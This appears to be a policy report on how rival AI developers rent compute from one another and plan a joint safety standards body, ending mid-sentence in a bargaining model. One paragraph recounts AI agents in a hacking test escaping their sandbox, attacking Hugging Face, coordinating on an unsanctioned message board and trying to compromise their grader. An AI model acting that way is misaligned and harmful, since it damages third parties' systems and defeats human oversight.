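# Shared computing power and joint safety bodies among AI developers: structure, order of steps, and dependence on one supplier

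## Why competing AI developers share compute and plan a joint safety body

Competing AI developers rent computing power from one another because chips are scarce. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents from Google, which makes Gemini, and both rent from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX became a competitor in February 2026, when it absorbed xAI, Musk's AI firm and the maker of the Grok models. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an organisation to set safety standards, a plan prompted by a loss of control over AI agents. Since many of the same companies are involved in both the leases and the safety plan, a developer may have to negotiate safety rules with a rival it relies on for chips.

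### Terms

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. For example, SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and roughly 220,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Compute is the largest item in a developer's budget. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion.

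A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable current AI models. Anthropic clearly fits this definition. SpaceX fits less clearly because its models have fallen behind on coding, but the law firm Holland & Knight counts it among the frontier laboratories, and this report uses the term the same way.

*Compute sharing* covers any arrangement in which one developer uses capacity that a rival or a common pool controls. This includes paid arrangements, such as Google's use of SpaceX's GPUs for $920 million a month.

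A *joint safety body* is an organisation that several developers set up to write, test or enforce safety rules for all of them. The current example is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees securities brokers in the United States.

*Economic integration* means commercial ties between developers that would be costly to undo, such as leases, shared facilities and shareholdings. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Microsoft develops its own models too, so it now has money in a competitor that is also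 a very large customer.

### Who supplies whom

SpaceX became a supplier to its rivals in May 2026, when it agreed to lease capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, in the terms of the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quoted. The lease to Google followed within weeks. SpaceX disclosed it on 5 June, and News Ghana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million* set out the terms. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and the processors and memory that go with them, after a build-up period at a reduced fee. Thirty-three months at the full rate come to a little over $30 billion. (The larger number in the title of The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) appears to be the same sum in Singapore dollars.)

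Not all of that $30 billion is guaranteed. If SpaceX had failed to deliver the GPUs by 30 September, Google could have left after a month's grace or taken less capacity for a lower fee. After 31 December 2026, either company may end the lease on 90 days' notice. If neither can give notice before that date, the lease binds both for about six months, or $5.5 billion in fees, and the remaining $25 billion or so depends on both choosing to continue. Both leases appear to be running. In late November, *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google.

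The older and larger flow of computing power runs from the cloud companies to Anthropic. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell it capacity, resell Claude to their customers, own shares in it and build models that compete with it. The table gives the main links as they stood in late 2026. Contract sizes for Anthropic come from the amended prospectus of 2 November, as broken down in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The end date for Microsoft comes from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*, and the shareholdings in Anthropic come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

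| Supplier | Customer | Reported size | Runs to | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Google | $920 million a month, about $30 billion | June 2029 | Rivals; Google owns roughly 5% of SpaceX |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Rivals |
| Google | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Rivals; Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $110 billion | April 2036 | Rivals; Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic |
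| Microsoft | Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Rivals; Microsoft is a shareholder |
| Broadcom | Anthropic | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Not reported | Broadcom is a shareholder |
| Nscale | Anthropic | $44.6 billion | 2033 | Infrastructure company |
| Lambda | Anthropic | $41.3 billion | 2034 | Infrastructure company |

Anthropic dominates the table partly because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. The best-known part of OpenAI's computing supply is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. None of those partners is a frontier developer, but OpenAI also has suppliers outside Stargate.

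Most of these contracts depend on Nvidia, which supplies the chips for both SpaceX leases and also owns shares in Anthropic. Anthropic has tried to reduce this dependence with software that spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic expects its AMD contract to exceed $20 billion, but that is small compared with the others, so it can move away from Nvidia mostly by relying more on Amazon or Google, which are both competitors.

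### What Anthropic has committed to

The total of Anthropic's commitments changed with successive versions of the prospectus, so any figure needs a date. In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft that listed at least $518 billion in spending over a decade with six partners, about 80 per cent of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. CNA carried the report as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. By 2 November the total was $895.4 billion. The filing of 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and Asianet Newsable gave the same total when the shares began trading on 19 November.

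Observer cautioned against comparing the later figure with the ten-year estimate, because the later figure includes purchase commitments and leases that run as far as 2045. Only part of the near-doubling in six weeks is therefore a real increase. Between the September draft and the public filing, the ceiling on the SpaceX agreements rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and Microsoft's minimum rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

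About $213.8 billion of the 2 November total may not be spent, because it was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval. The other roughly $680 billion had no such conditions. However, the total excluded between $125 billion and $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive from 2028 to 2031. In the year to 30 September 2027, $70.7 billion falls due. Anthropic's revenue was running at an annual rate of $81 billion in October 2026, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic can meet those payments if it keeps growing or keeps raising money, and it has little freedom to stop buying.

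### Why rent from a rival

Demand grew faster than anyone could build data centres. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a developer conference in May that the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was on a path that could lead to eightyfold growth. Customers had complained for months about usage limits and outages. Waiting for new data centres would have meant turning customers away. Infobae reported that when demand exceeded the compute Anthropic had under contract, the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those of long-term deals.

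Google's case is more surprising. Shah (2026), in *Google to pay SpaceX $920 million monthly for AI compute hardware*, noted that many consider Google the largest single owner of AI compute in the world, and its parent company had committed more than $180 billion to capital spending that year. Google still ran short when use of Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, exceeded its forecasts. A Google spokesperson called the SpaceX lease "bridge capacity", to use until Google's own buildings are ready. Evidently, a developer with ample compute over a five-year period can still have far too little for the next six months, and rivals are among the few parties with chips already running.

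It is less clear why SpaceX had chips to rent out. In its filing, SpaceX said it could train Grok 5 at its newer site, Colossus II, while giving outside customers access to "select compute capacity". By this account, the capacity was spare. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a different explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX rented the site out because it could not make it work for its own models. According to Bloomberg, SpaceX had delays passing data between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away, with an ageing network and mixed generations of Nvidia chips.

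The difference matters to a tenant because an owner whose product is selling poorly will want the chips back when sales recover. If the owner instead finds the site awkward for its own training, it has less reason to reclaim the site, whatever happens to Grok. It is unclear from the public evidence which account is right, and both could be partly true.

SpaceX had a financial reason to sign in either case. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI segment had $818 million in revenue and an operating loss of $2.5 billion. At the full rate, Google's lease alone brings in $2.76 billion a quarter, more than three times that revenue. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public.

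Musk also changed his mind about Anthropic, which he had called "evil" earlier in the year. In May he wrote that he had spent time with its senior staff to understand how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and "was impressed". The remark accompanied a lucrative contract, so it supports only limited conclusions. It does show the owner of a data centre judging his tenant's safety practices informally, without an agreed standard.

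### From the July attack to a joint body

The push for common rules came from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) try to break into software. About 1,200 agents escaped their closed environment, and hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Holland & Knight's account, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on its next model. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", citing the attack as evidence that existing safeguards were insufficient and arguing that developers should slow down until safety research caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk joined the call the same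 day. OpenAI announced the work on a standards body three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Amodei's essay proposed three steps. In the first, each developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, lasting, employee-like access to its systems. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits. For instance, a model that shows a dangerous ability would have to pass set tests before its developer could train it further or release it. The third step extends coordination to non-democratic governments, with inspections to verify that everyone complies.

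A developer can take the first step alone, the second requires competitors to agree, and the third is a matter for governments. A joint safety body would be useful for the second step, parts of which Amodei conceded are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He suggested limiting, among other things, the amount of compute used for training, and developers now sell compute to each other. SpaceX supplies compute to two of the three companies planning the body but is not reported to be involved in the planning, although Musk endorsed the essay.

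Anyone who designs or judges such arrangements must therefore decide who should control the shared capacity, who should write the safety rules, and whether the same organisation should do both. They must also decide whether developers should agree on rules before they tie their businesses together, afterwards, or in the same negotiation, although some developers have already formed commercial ties through the leases of 2026. Finally, they must judge how much dependence on one supplier is tolerable for a developer, or for a safety body whose members share that supplier. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) wrote of "risky interdependencies" in the industry when only the first of the SpaceX leases was public.

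## Choosing a form of compute sharing

A developer short of chips for a few months needs a different arrangement from a group of developers that want to slow down together. Five forms of compute sharing are in use or have serious advocates: a lease from a rival, a mutual reserve that members draw on when short, capacity donated to outside safety researchers, a jointly owned facility, and a joint laboratory that also builds the models. A lease is enough for a temporary shortage. A mutual reserve saves little if its members are busy at the same times. Donated capacity and jointly owned facilities can serve safety directly. A joint laboratory makes sense only if the leading developers are willing to merge their work.

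Parties that don't own the chips can still control them. One may decide who uses them, and another may be able to cut a user off. The European Coal and Steel Community, for example, put mines and mills under a common authority without changing who owned them.

### The five forms

In a lease, the rival owns the hardware, the contract fixes how much of it the tenant gets, and the tenant decides what to run. The rival can physically cut the tenant off at any time, and can do so lawfully when the contract allows it. Anthropic is in this position as a tenant at SpaceX's data centre. The rival can also estimate from power use and network traffic how much work the tenant is doing and when, even if it never reads the tenant's data. Confidential computing, a chip feature that hides data from whoever runs the machine, would protect the data itself. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*,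 noted that most people considered the feature impractical for frontier models because a full-size model did not fit into the protected part of the chip. A lease has no safety purpose of its own. The parties can add safety conditions, but a competitor then enforces them and may profit from finding a breach.

A mutual reserve is spare capacity that several developers keep for whichever of them runs short. Each member would normally own the chips in its own buildings, and a neutral operator would decide who may use them. The member hosting the chips could still refuse to release them, and would be most tempted to refuse when it needed them itself. It would also see as much of a borrower's work as it would if it were leasing the chips out. The reserve would help safety indirectly, because a developer that had to close a site after an incident could keep serving its customers, so the closure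 would disrupt its business less.

A donor that gives chip time or model access still owns the capacity. It can choose the researchers itself or let a funding agency choose them. It can also stop giving or give less than it promised. OpenAI reportedly gave even its own safety team less compute than it had promised. If the donor gives model access, it can usually read what the researchers send, which is a problem for those looking for faults in its product. Even so, donation serves safety more directly than any other form of compute sharing, because outsiders need a great deal of compute to run large tests on large models.

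A jointly owned facility belongs to a company or public body in which the users hold shares. Its board divides the capacity, typically in proportion to what each member paid, and can exclude a member by whatever majority its rules require. How much members see of one another's work depends on how they design the building. Brundage suggested a joint venture in which companies share power and physical security but each has chips reserved for its own use. EuroHPC, a European consortium that pools supercomputers, is a public version. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) examined its potential for AI research. Joint ownership improves safety by giving members a common level of security, since they can pay for one strong set of defences and admit one team of inspectors.

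In a joint laboratory, members pool staff and research secrets as well as chips. Management allocates the hardware, and the governing council can remove a member. Staff see one another's work unless management divides it up. Brundage wanted to try dividing it so that a single leaker could take only part of it. The ambitious safety purpose is to stop members from racing one another, so that they can hold back a model without losing customers to each other.

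### How existing pools divide capacity

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) is a large pool that works by pledges. It stores and processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European physics laboratory CERN. CIEMAT, a Spanish research centre, put its size at 167 sites in 42 countries, with more than a million processor cores, about 1.4 exabytes of disk and 2.9 exabytes of tape (an exabyte is a million terabytes). *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC* (Litmaath, 2026) more cautiously put the number of sites at over 140.

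The teams running the collider's experiments first request the computing capacity they need. According to WLCG's *New MoU Preparation*, a scrutiny group examines the requests and recommends amounts to a review board of funding agencies and managers, which meets each April and October. Countries then pledge capacity for the following year. The deadline for 2027 pledges was 14 September 2026.

Each country owes computing resources in proportion to its part in an experiment. ALICE, one of the experiments, divides its upkeep, excluding CERN's part, into 535 shares. The American groups hold 44 of these, or 8.22 per cent. In 2026 ALICE required 1,530 units of processing power and 179 petabytes of disk, so the American groups owed 125.8 units and 14.7 petabytes (ALICE-USA, 2026). Under this rule a country cannot take a large part in the physics and leave others to provide the computing.

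The committee does scrutinize requests. In spring 2026 it proposed cuts on the order of 10 petabytes, mostly to disk, which led to exchanges with ALICE and CMS, while the other two large experiments kept what they had asked for, according to WLCG minutes. Past use gives the committee a reason to be strict. For 2023, it recommended 213 petabytes of tape storage for ALICE and the sites pledged 218.7, but the experiment used 157.5, according to figures that Sinervo (2024) presented.

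Pledges are minimums, and sites often provide more. Campana (2024) told the committee overseeing the experiments that the experiments were benefiting from over 40 per cent extra capacity. His chart of delivered computing also shows a drop in the winter of 2022–23, which he attributed to the energy crisis. Even a pool spread over dozens of countries can lose capacity in many places at once.

The legal design of the grid's memorandum is worth copying. *WLCG MoU Annexes* (Jones, 2022) explains that members sign only the main text, and that changing it would require everyone to sign again. The pledges and service levels are in annexes, which the members are supposed to review every year. Voting power does not follow capacity everywhere, since each country has one vote in the forum where experiments and computing centres meet, however many centres it runs. Almost twenty years after the first draft,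 Jones also asked whether the rules on joining and leaving were clear, a question AI developers would have to settle sooner.

Rivals would find it hard to reproduce the grid's scrutiny groups and its yearly cycle. A scrutiny group can judge a request only if it knows what the applicant plans to do, and a developer's training plans are among its most valuable secrets. The yearly cycle is slow. A new centre in Bucharest won full endorsement in June 2026, but its pledges will not take effect until 2027, whereas Google and Anthropic wanted chips within months.

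The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the closest working model for donated capacity. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it in January 2024 as a two-year pilot to give researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models. Public supercomputers supplied the core of its computing power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the initial machines together equalled about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a time when Meta and Microsoft had each reportedly bought more than 150,000. Summit, which was due to retire in October 2024, accounted for 87.5 per cent of the total. Most of the machines were available to the pilot for only part of the year. All the time allocated to AI projects would have been enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4.

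Companies also contributed. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia, including $24 million of cloud computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the social effects of AI. Anthropic gave ten researchers access to Claude for work on climate change. Donors therefore decided part of the research agenda when they chose what to give. The amounts are also small by the standards of 2026. Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave one million GPU-hours, enough to run 114 GPUs for a year. The 110,000 GPUs in Google's lease from SpaceX would use that many in about nine hours.

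NSF has since paid for more hardware of its own. Additions at one centre give the pilot 2.6 million GPU-hours a year, measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. That is equivalent to roughly 300 A100s running all year.

Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026, when NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it. The award pays for coordination, a portal and user support, so agencies and donors must still provide the computing itself. GovExec (2026) described the resource as becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure, and MeriTalk reported that senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it formally.

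Making access free does not ensure that it is spread evenly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that from 2014 to 2023 the most research-intensive US universities had about 71 per cent of the users of national computing resources and about three-quarters of the computing time. If developers donate capacity for safety research, an independent allocator should probably reserve some for small groups and pay for engineers to help them use it.

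### What a mutual reserve would save

Three developers are unlikely to have their worst compute shortages in the same month, so a mutual reserve can be smaller than three separate reserves combined. How much smaller depends almost entirely on whether their shortages do fall at different times.

Suppose each of three developers needs 100 units of compute on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much demand varies) of 20. Each wants enough to cover demand up to two standard deviations above the average, which suffices about 98 per cent of the time if demand follows a normal distribution. Without sharing, each developer holds 140 units, for a total of 420.

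A pool needs to cover only swings in total demand. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for each pair of developers whose demand moves together. For n developers with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between any two, the variance is nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ². The standard deviation of the total is therefore

σ√(n + n(n−1)ρ)

With independent demand, ρ is zero and the formula gives a standard deviation of 20 × √3, or 34.6. Adding two standard deviations to the average of 300 gives a pool of about 369 units. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is 55.9 and the pool needs about 412 units.

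The last column of the table shows the difference in dollars, assuming that one unit is 1,000 GPUs and costs about $8.4 million a month, the rate Google pays SpaceX.

| Correlation between developers | Units the pool needs | Units saved | Saving per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 354 | 66 | $555 million |
| 0 | 369 | 51 | $424 million |
| 0.5 | 398 | 22 | $184 million |
| 0.8 | 412 | 8 | $69 million |
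| 1 | 420 | 0 | 0 |

Adding members does not make pooling worthwhile if correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.8, a developer alone needs a reserve of 40 units, a pool of three needs 37 per member, and a pool of ten needs 36. The reserve per member never falls below 2σ√ρ, which is just under 36 in this case, however many developers join.

Developers' demand for compute is probably highly correlated. They sell similar products to similar customers, so a surge of interest in AI agents affects all of them. They respond to each other's releases, so their training runs cluster together, and their business users work the same hours. Anthropic and Google both ran short of compute in the first half of 2026 and turned to the same supplier within weeks.

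Some forces make developers' demand for compute less correlated. When a customer switches developers, demand falls at one and rises at the other. A developer that pauses training after an accident, as OpenAI did, frees chips that others could use. The correlation does not appear to be public, so prospective members should have a neutral analyst estimate it from their usage records before they design anything else.

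The calculation also assumes that the average is known, which makes every version of the reserve look better than it is. A reserve sized for swings of 20 per cent would not have covered Anthropic's unplanned growth in 2026. Without a pool, one developer can run out while the others carry on, but the members of a pool may all run out together and need a rule for dividing what is left. The case for a reserve is stronger if members run interruptible training jobs on it, because the chips are then useful between emergencies.

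### Why "CERN for AI" means several things

Most proposals for jointly owned facilities and joint laboratories are called "CERN for AI". The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, reportedly catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. Some would create a publicly funded counterweight to the companies, or an international institute that tests models. Others would give Europe more computing power, or set up a joint project to build frontier models.

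Proposals for a "CERN for AI" vary this much because CERN combines several features, and each advocate borrows a different one. CERN is a shared machine too expensive for any one country, an open scientific community, and an intergovernmental organisation. According to Chatham House, a policy institute in London, each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council and has one vote, and a simple majority decides. The version that Chatham House examined would coordinate safety research and would probably not control the most capable models. *Building CERN for AI*, from the International Centre for Future Generations, instead proposes a European institution that builds trustworthy AI. The think tank criticised earlier proposals for focusing narrowly on AI in science and academia.

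Other proposals would change who builds frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership among the United States, its allies and companies that would start with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one. They reason that a model is software, so both countries can have it at no extra cost. A promise to share would not be credible on its own, because either side could keep a better model secret, but neither would have a better model to hide if the joint laboratory were the best in the world. The two countries would also split the compute for running the model roughly equally, since a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies.

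Brundage's version is a coalition of companies and countries that grows over time and eventually becomes the leading developer. It would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work out how to make very capable AI safe, and only then scale up and distribute the results. He put security first because anything the partners pooled earlier would probably be stolen. He wanted one project to be far ahead of the rest so that it could take its time over safety without a careless rival catching up. He acknowledged that the idea lacked a detailed plan that would suit the interests of companies and countries, and that he was not sure it was the right plan overall.

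*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), hosted by Oxford's AI governance initiative, addresses dependence on foreign AI suppliers. It puts the United States' share of global AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, to pool compute, researchers and data and build frontier models together. In their view, the alternatives are to import closed models that the supplier can withdraw, adopt open models that lag behind, or pay for national champions that duplicate one another's work.

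Their economic argument for pooling is sound. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can split one bill. The cost of running it grows with use, and each country can pay for its own. They projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading cluster of chips $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion. The partnership could begin by renting compute, but they warned that renting creates substantial vulnerabilities over time.

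Abecassis and colleagues' estimate of what it takes to compete looks low a year later. They valued the EU's computing commitments at more than €20 billion, while Anthropic alone has $70.7 billion in compute payments due in the year to September 2027. The sums are not strictly comparable, because much of Anthropic's capacity serves customers. Abecassis and colleagues also said that keeping up would need significantly more investment, and they hoped to save money by concentrating on a few promising lines of research, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. The partnership's effect on safety is uncertain, because it would add another developer to the race, though one that answers to several governments.

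Chatham House collected further objections to a central project. Large scientific collaborations run late and over budget, although chips are modular and a data centre can grow faster than a particle accelerator. A safety institute without the best models would depend on companies to tell it what those models can do, and the companies could come to dominate it. Moving safety researchers there would take them away from the laboratories where the risks arise. Copying models to a central site would give thieves another place to steal them.

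A laboratory that did have the best models would avoid some of these problems, but the power it gave to whoever controlled it would be a worse one. Brundage warned that someone might take over the project illicitly. He proposed regular attack tests, protection for whistleblowers and clear records of who can change a model's behaviour. These would help against a rogue insider but would do less against a governing council that openly misused its authority.

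The most serious difficulty is that no form of compute sharing is both feasible and useful. Governments could found a new public laboratory fairly soon, but it would start behind the companies and give them no reason to slow down. A merger of the leading developers could slow the race, but none of them has offered to merge. The standards body that three of them are planning would leave each with its own chips and models.

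### Matching form to purpose

Designers should decide what the compute sharing is for, then choose the least demanding form that serves that purpose, because arrangements become harder to reverse as they get closer to a joint laboratory.

| Purpose | Form | What must be true for it to work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a shortage until new buildings are ready | Lease from a rival | The tenant can move its work before the owner can end the lease | A competitor can cut the tenant off |
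| Absorb separate surges, or keep serving customers while a site is closed | Mutual reserve | Members' peaks fall at different times, and a neutral operator can release the chips | Saves about 2 per cent at a correlation of 0.8 |
| Let outsiders test models and study safety | Donated capacity | An independent body picks the researchers, and the donor commits for the length of the project | Small amounts that the donor can steer or withdraw |
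| Raise security and simplify inspection | Jointly owned facility with separate chips for each member | Members accept the same guards, rules and inspectors | One site failure affects every member |
| Slow frontier development without handing the lead to a rival | Joint laboratory | The leading developers join, and everyone outside stays well behind | Concentrates power, and no leading developer has offered to merge |

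## Deciding whether common rules or shared compute should come first

A safety rule that places a heavy burden on a developer should come before shared compute, and the developer should carry it out, or put up money as security, before it gets the chips. Less burdensome rules can wait. This recommendation draws on three positions. Some authors would settle rules first, because parties that can still walk away can insist on terms. Others would share first, because ties build trust and give partners something to lose. A third group would have the parties exchange concessions in small, matched steps. Most of these authors wrote about firms or states, so their arguments apply only roughly to AI developers.

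### Rules first

The argument has three premises:

1. Before signing, each developer can still deal with someone else, so it can turn away a partner that rejects a rule.
2. After signing, each makes investments that are worth less without the other. A tenant adapts its software to the owner's site and promises service to its customers, so leaving would cost it more than never having signed.
3. A developer accepts a costly rule only if it gains something by accepting or loses something by refusing.

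A developer that wants a rule should therefore ask for it while it can still withhold its signature. A party that had many possible partners before signing a contract has, in effect, only one afterwards. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). The remaining partner can then demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. Brundage's plan to put security before pooling follows a similar order, though he was concerned about theft rather than bargaining power.

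The first premise is weak when chips are scarce. Anthropic was turning customers away in May 2026 and could hardly have refused SpaceX's capacity over a safety clause. SpaceX also needed the deal, because its AI segment was losing money and a share sale was weeks away. Before signing, the party that can wait longer has more bargaining power, and that may not be the party that wants the rule. A tenant in Anthropic's position can still ask for rules that burden the owner little, and ask for more when it next expands the lease.

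Insisting on rules first may also produce no rules. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the longer an agreement will bind, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms. Something similar happened in 2026, though over regulation rather than a lease. The White House drafted an order for a public-private AI regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Developers can lower the stakes by giving each rule a review date, or by agreeing at first only on who will decide later questions.

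A third objection concerns developers outside the founding group. The Straits Times reported that the head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them. Cohere has since signed an international pledge on testing and common standards, so its complaint seems to be about who writes the rules. Founders can meet this objection by giving later members a real vote on changes. Sharing compute first would not help Cohere, because the partners would still write the rules later, when they already depended on each other.

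### Shared compute first

Here the premises concern what happens to partners after they begin to work together:

1. Shared operations create problems that only common rules can solve. If one tenant's agents escape their test environment, for example, they may reach the systems of another tenant on the same site.
2. Each partner comes to rely on the arrangement, so the threat of expulsion carries more weight.
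3. Partners see whether the others keep their word, which strangers cannot.

On this view, after a year of sharing, rivals will accept rules they would have rejected at the start. Ernst Haas made the classic case in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. He used "spillover" to mean the pressure that integration in one sector creates to integrate others. Among writers on AI, Goldstein and Salib rely on integration most heavily, since their joint laboratory is meant to replace a promise that neither country could trust.

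One partner may depend more on the other, however. Albert Hirschman, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), argued that trade gives power to the country that could more easily do without it. In June 2026 SpaceX presented itself as the less dependent partner, telling the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the Anthropic agreements ended, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary comparing the two companies' filings. By the third quarter, 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue came from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. SpaceX now has more to lose, although it could still find other customers if chips stay scarce. The balance of dependence shifted within months, so partners cannot assume that the one they design will last.

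Commercial ties can also give partners a common interest in weak rules. SpaceX earns its fee from Anthropic's demand for compute, which would fall under a limit on training compute, as Amodei has suggested. Anthropic has committed roughly $680 billion unconditionally, so a slowdown that held back its revenue would hurt it more now than before it signed. Supporters of sharing first can reply that many safety rules don't reduce demand for compute, and that outside testing increases it. That reply doesn't apply to limits on the pace of development, which several leading developers now say they want.

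Finally, rivals may not need ties to cooperate. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), from a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, lists enemies that united against an urgent threat. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists interrupted a civil war to fight Japan. If fear is enough of a motive, developers can agree on rules before they share anything. But MIRI also observed that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and its examples are all wars against an outside enemy. Developers would be restraining themselves, and each would profit if only the others did so. Ties may therefore be more useful for keeping an agreement going after the fear fades than for starting one.

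### Small matched steps

Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties who cannot trust each other with a large bargain should divide it into many small ones. Neither side then risks much at any step, and a party that cheats early loses all the later bargains. The psychologist Charles Osgood, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), added a way to begin. One side announces a modest concession, makes it without waiting for agreement, and invites the other to respond in kind.

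Suppose a developer gives up 9 units of value by carrying out its part of a safety agreement. If it does everything at once and its partner then withholds the compute, it loses all 9. If the two divide the exchange into five equal steps, the developer stops the first time its partner withholds compute and loses only 1.8.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that rules be introduced in stages. Developers would at first voluntarily share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's unilateral commitment to admit outside evaluators resembles Osgood's opening move, and Business Today reported that Altman soon said OpenAI would follow. Neither company asked for compute in return, so the episode supports taking small steps on rules but does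 not test whether developers can trade commitments on rules for chips.

Some safety measures cannot be split into useful steps. A partly built security system protects very little, and an agreement to hold back a model works only if all the leading developers keep it at once. Working in steps also takes time, which is a serious drawback when models improve every few months. Compute, however, tends to arrive in portions. Anthropic's monthly fee to SpaceX was to rise from $1.25 billion under the June terms to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the compute, which Anthropic expected in December. The two companies could have tied a safety measure to each delivery.

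The last step in any such series is a problem, because a party that has received everything has nothing more to gain by behaving well. Partners can ease this problem by keeping the contract renewable, so that no delivery is clearly the last.

### A small bargaining model

The following model illustrates when sharing first can support a costlier rule than making access conditional. The numbers are invented. It considers one member and four quantities:

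- G is what the compute deal is worth to the member, compared with its best alternative.
- c is what a safety rule costs it.
- s is the further cost of leaving once the member has integrated, such as the cost of moving its work.
- q is the probability that the others carry out a threat to expel it from the compute deal if it breaks the rule.

If the others offer the deal only to members that accept the rule, a member gets G − c by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it accepts when c is at most G.

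Now suppose the member has already integrated. If it complies, it gets G − c. If it breaks the rule, it keeps G with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it loses the deal and pays s as well. Its expected payoff from breaking the rule is (1 − q)G − qs. Compliance is at least as good when

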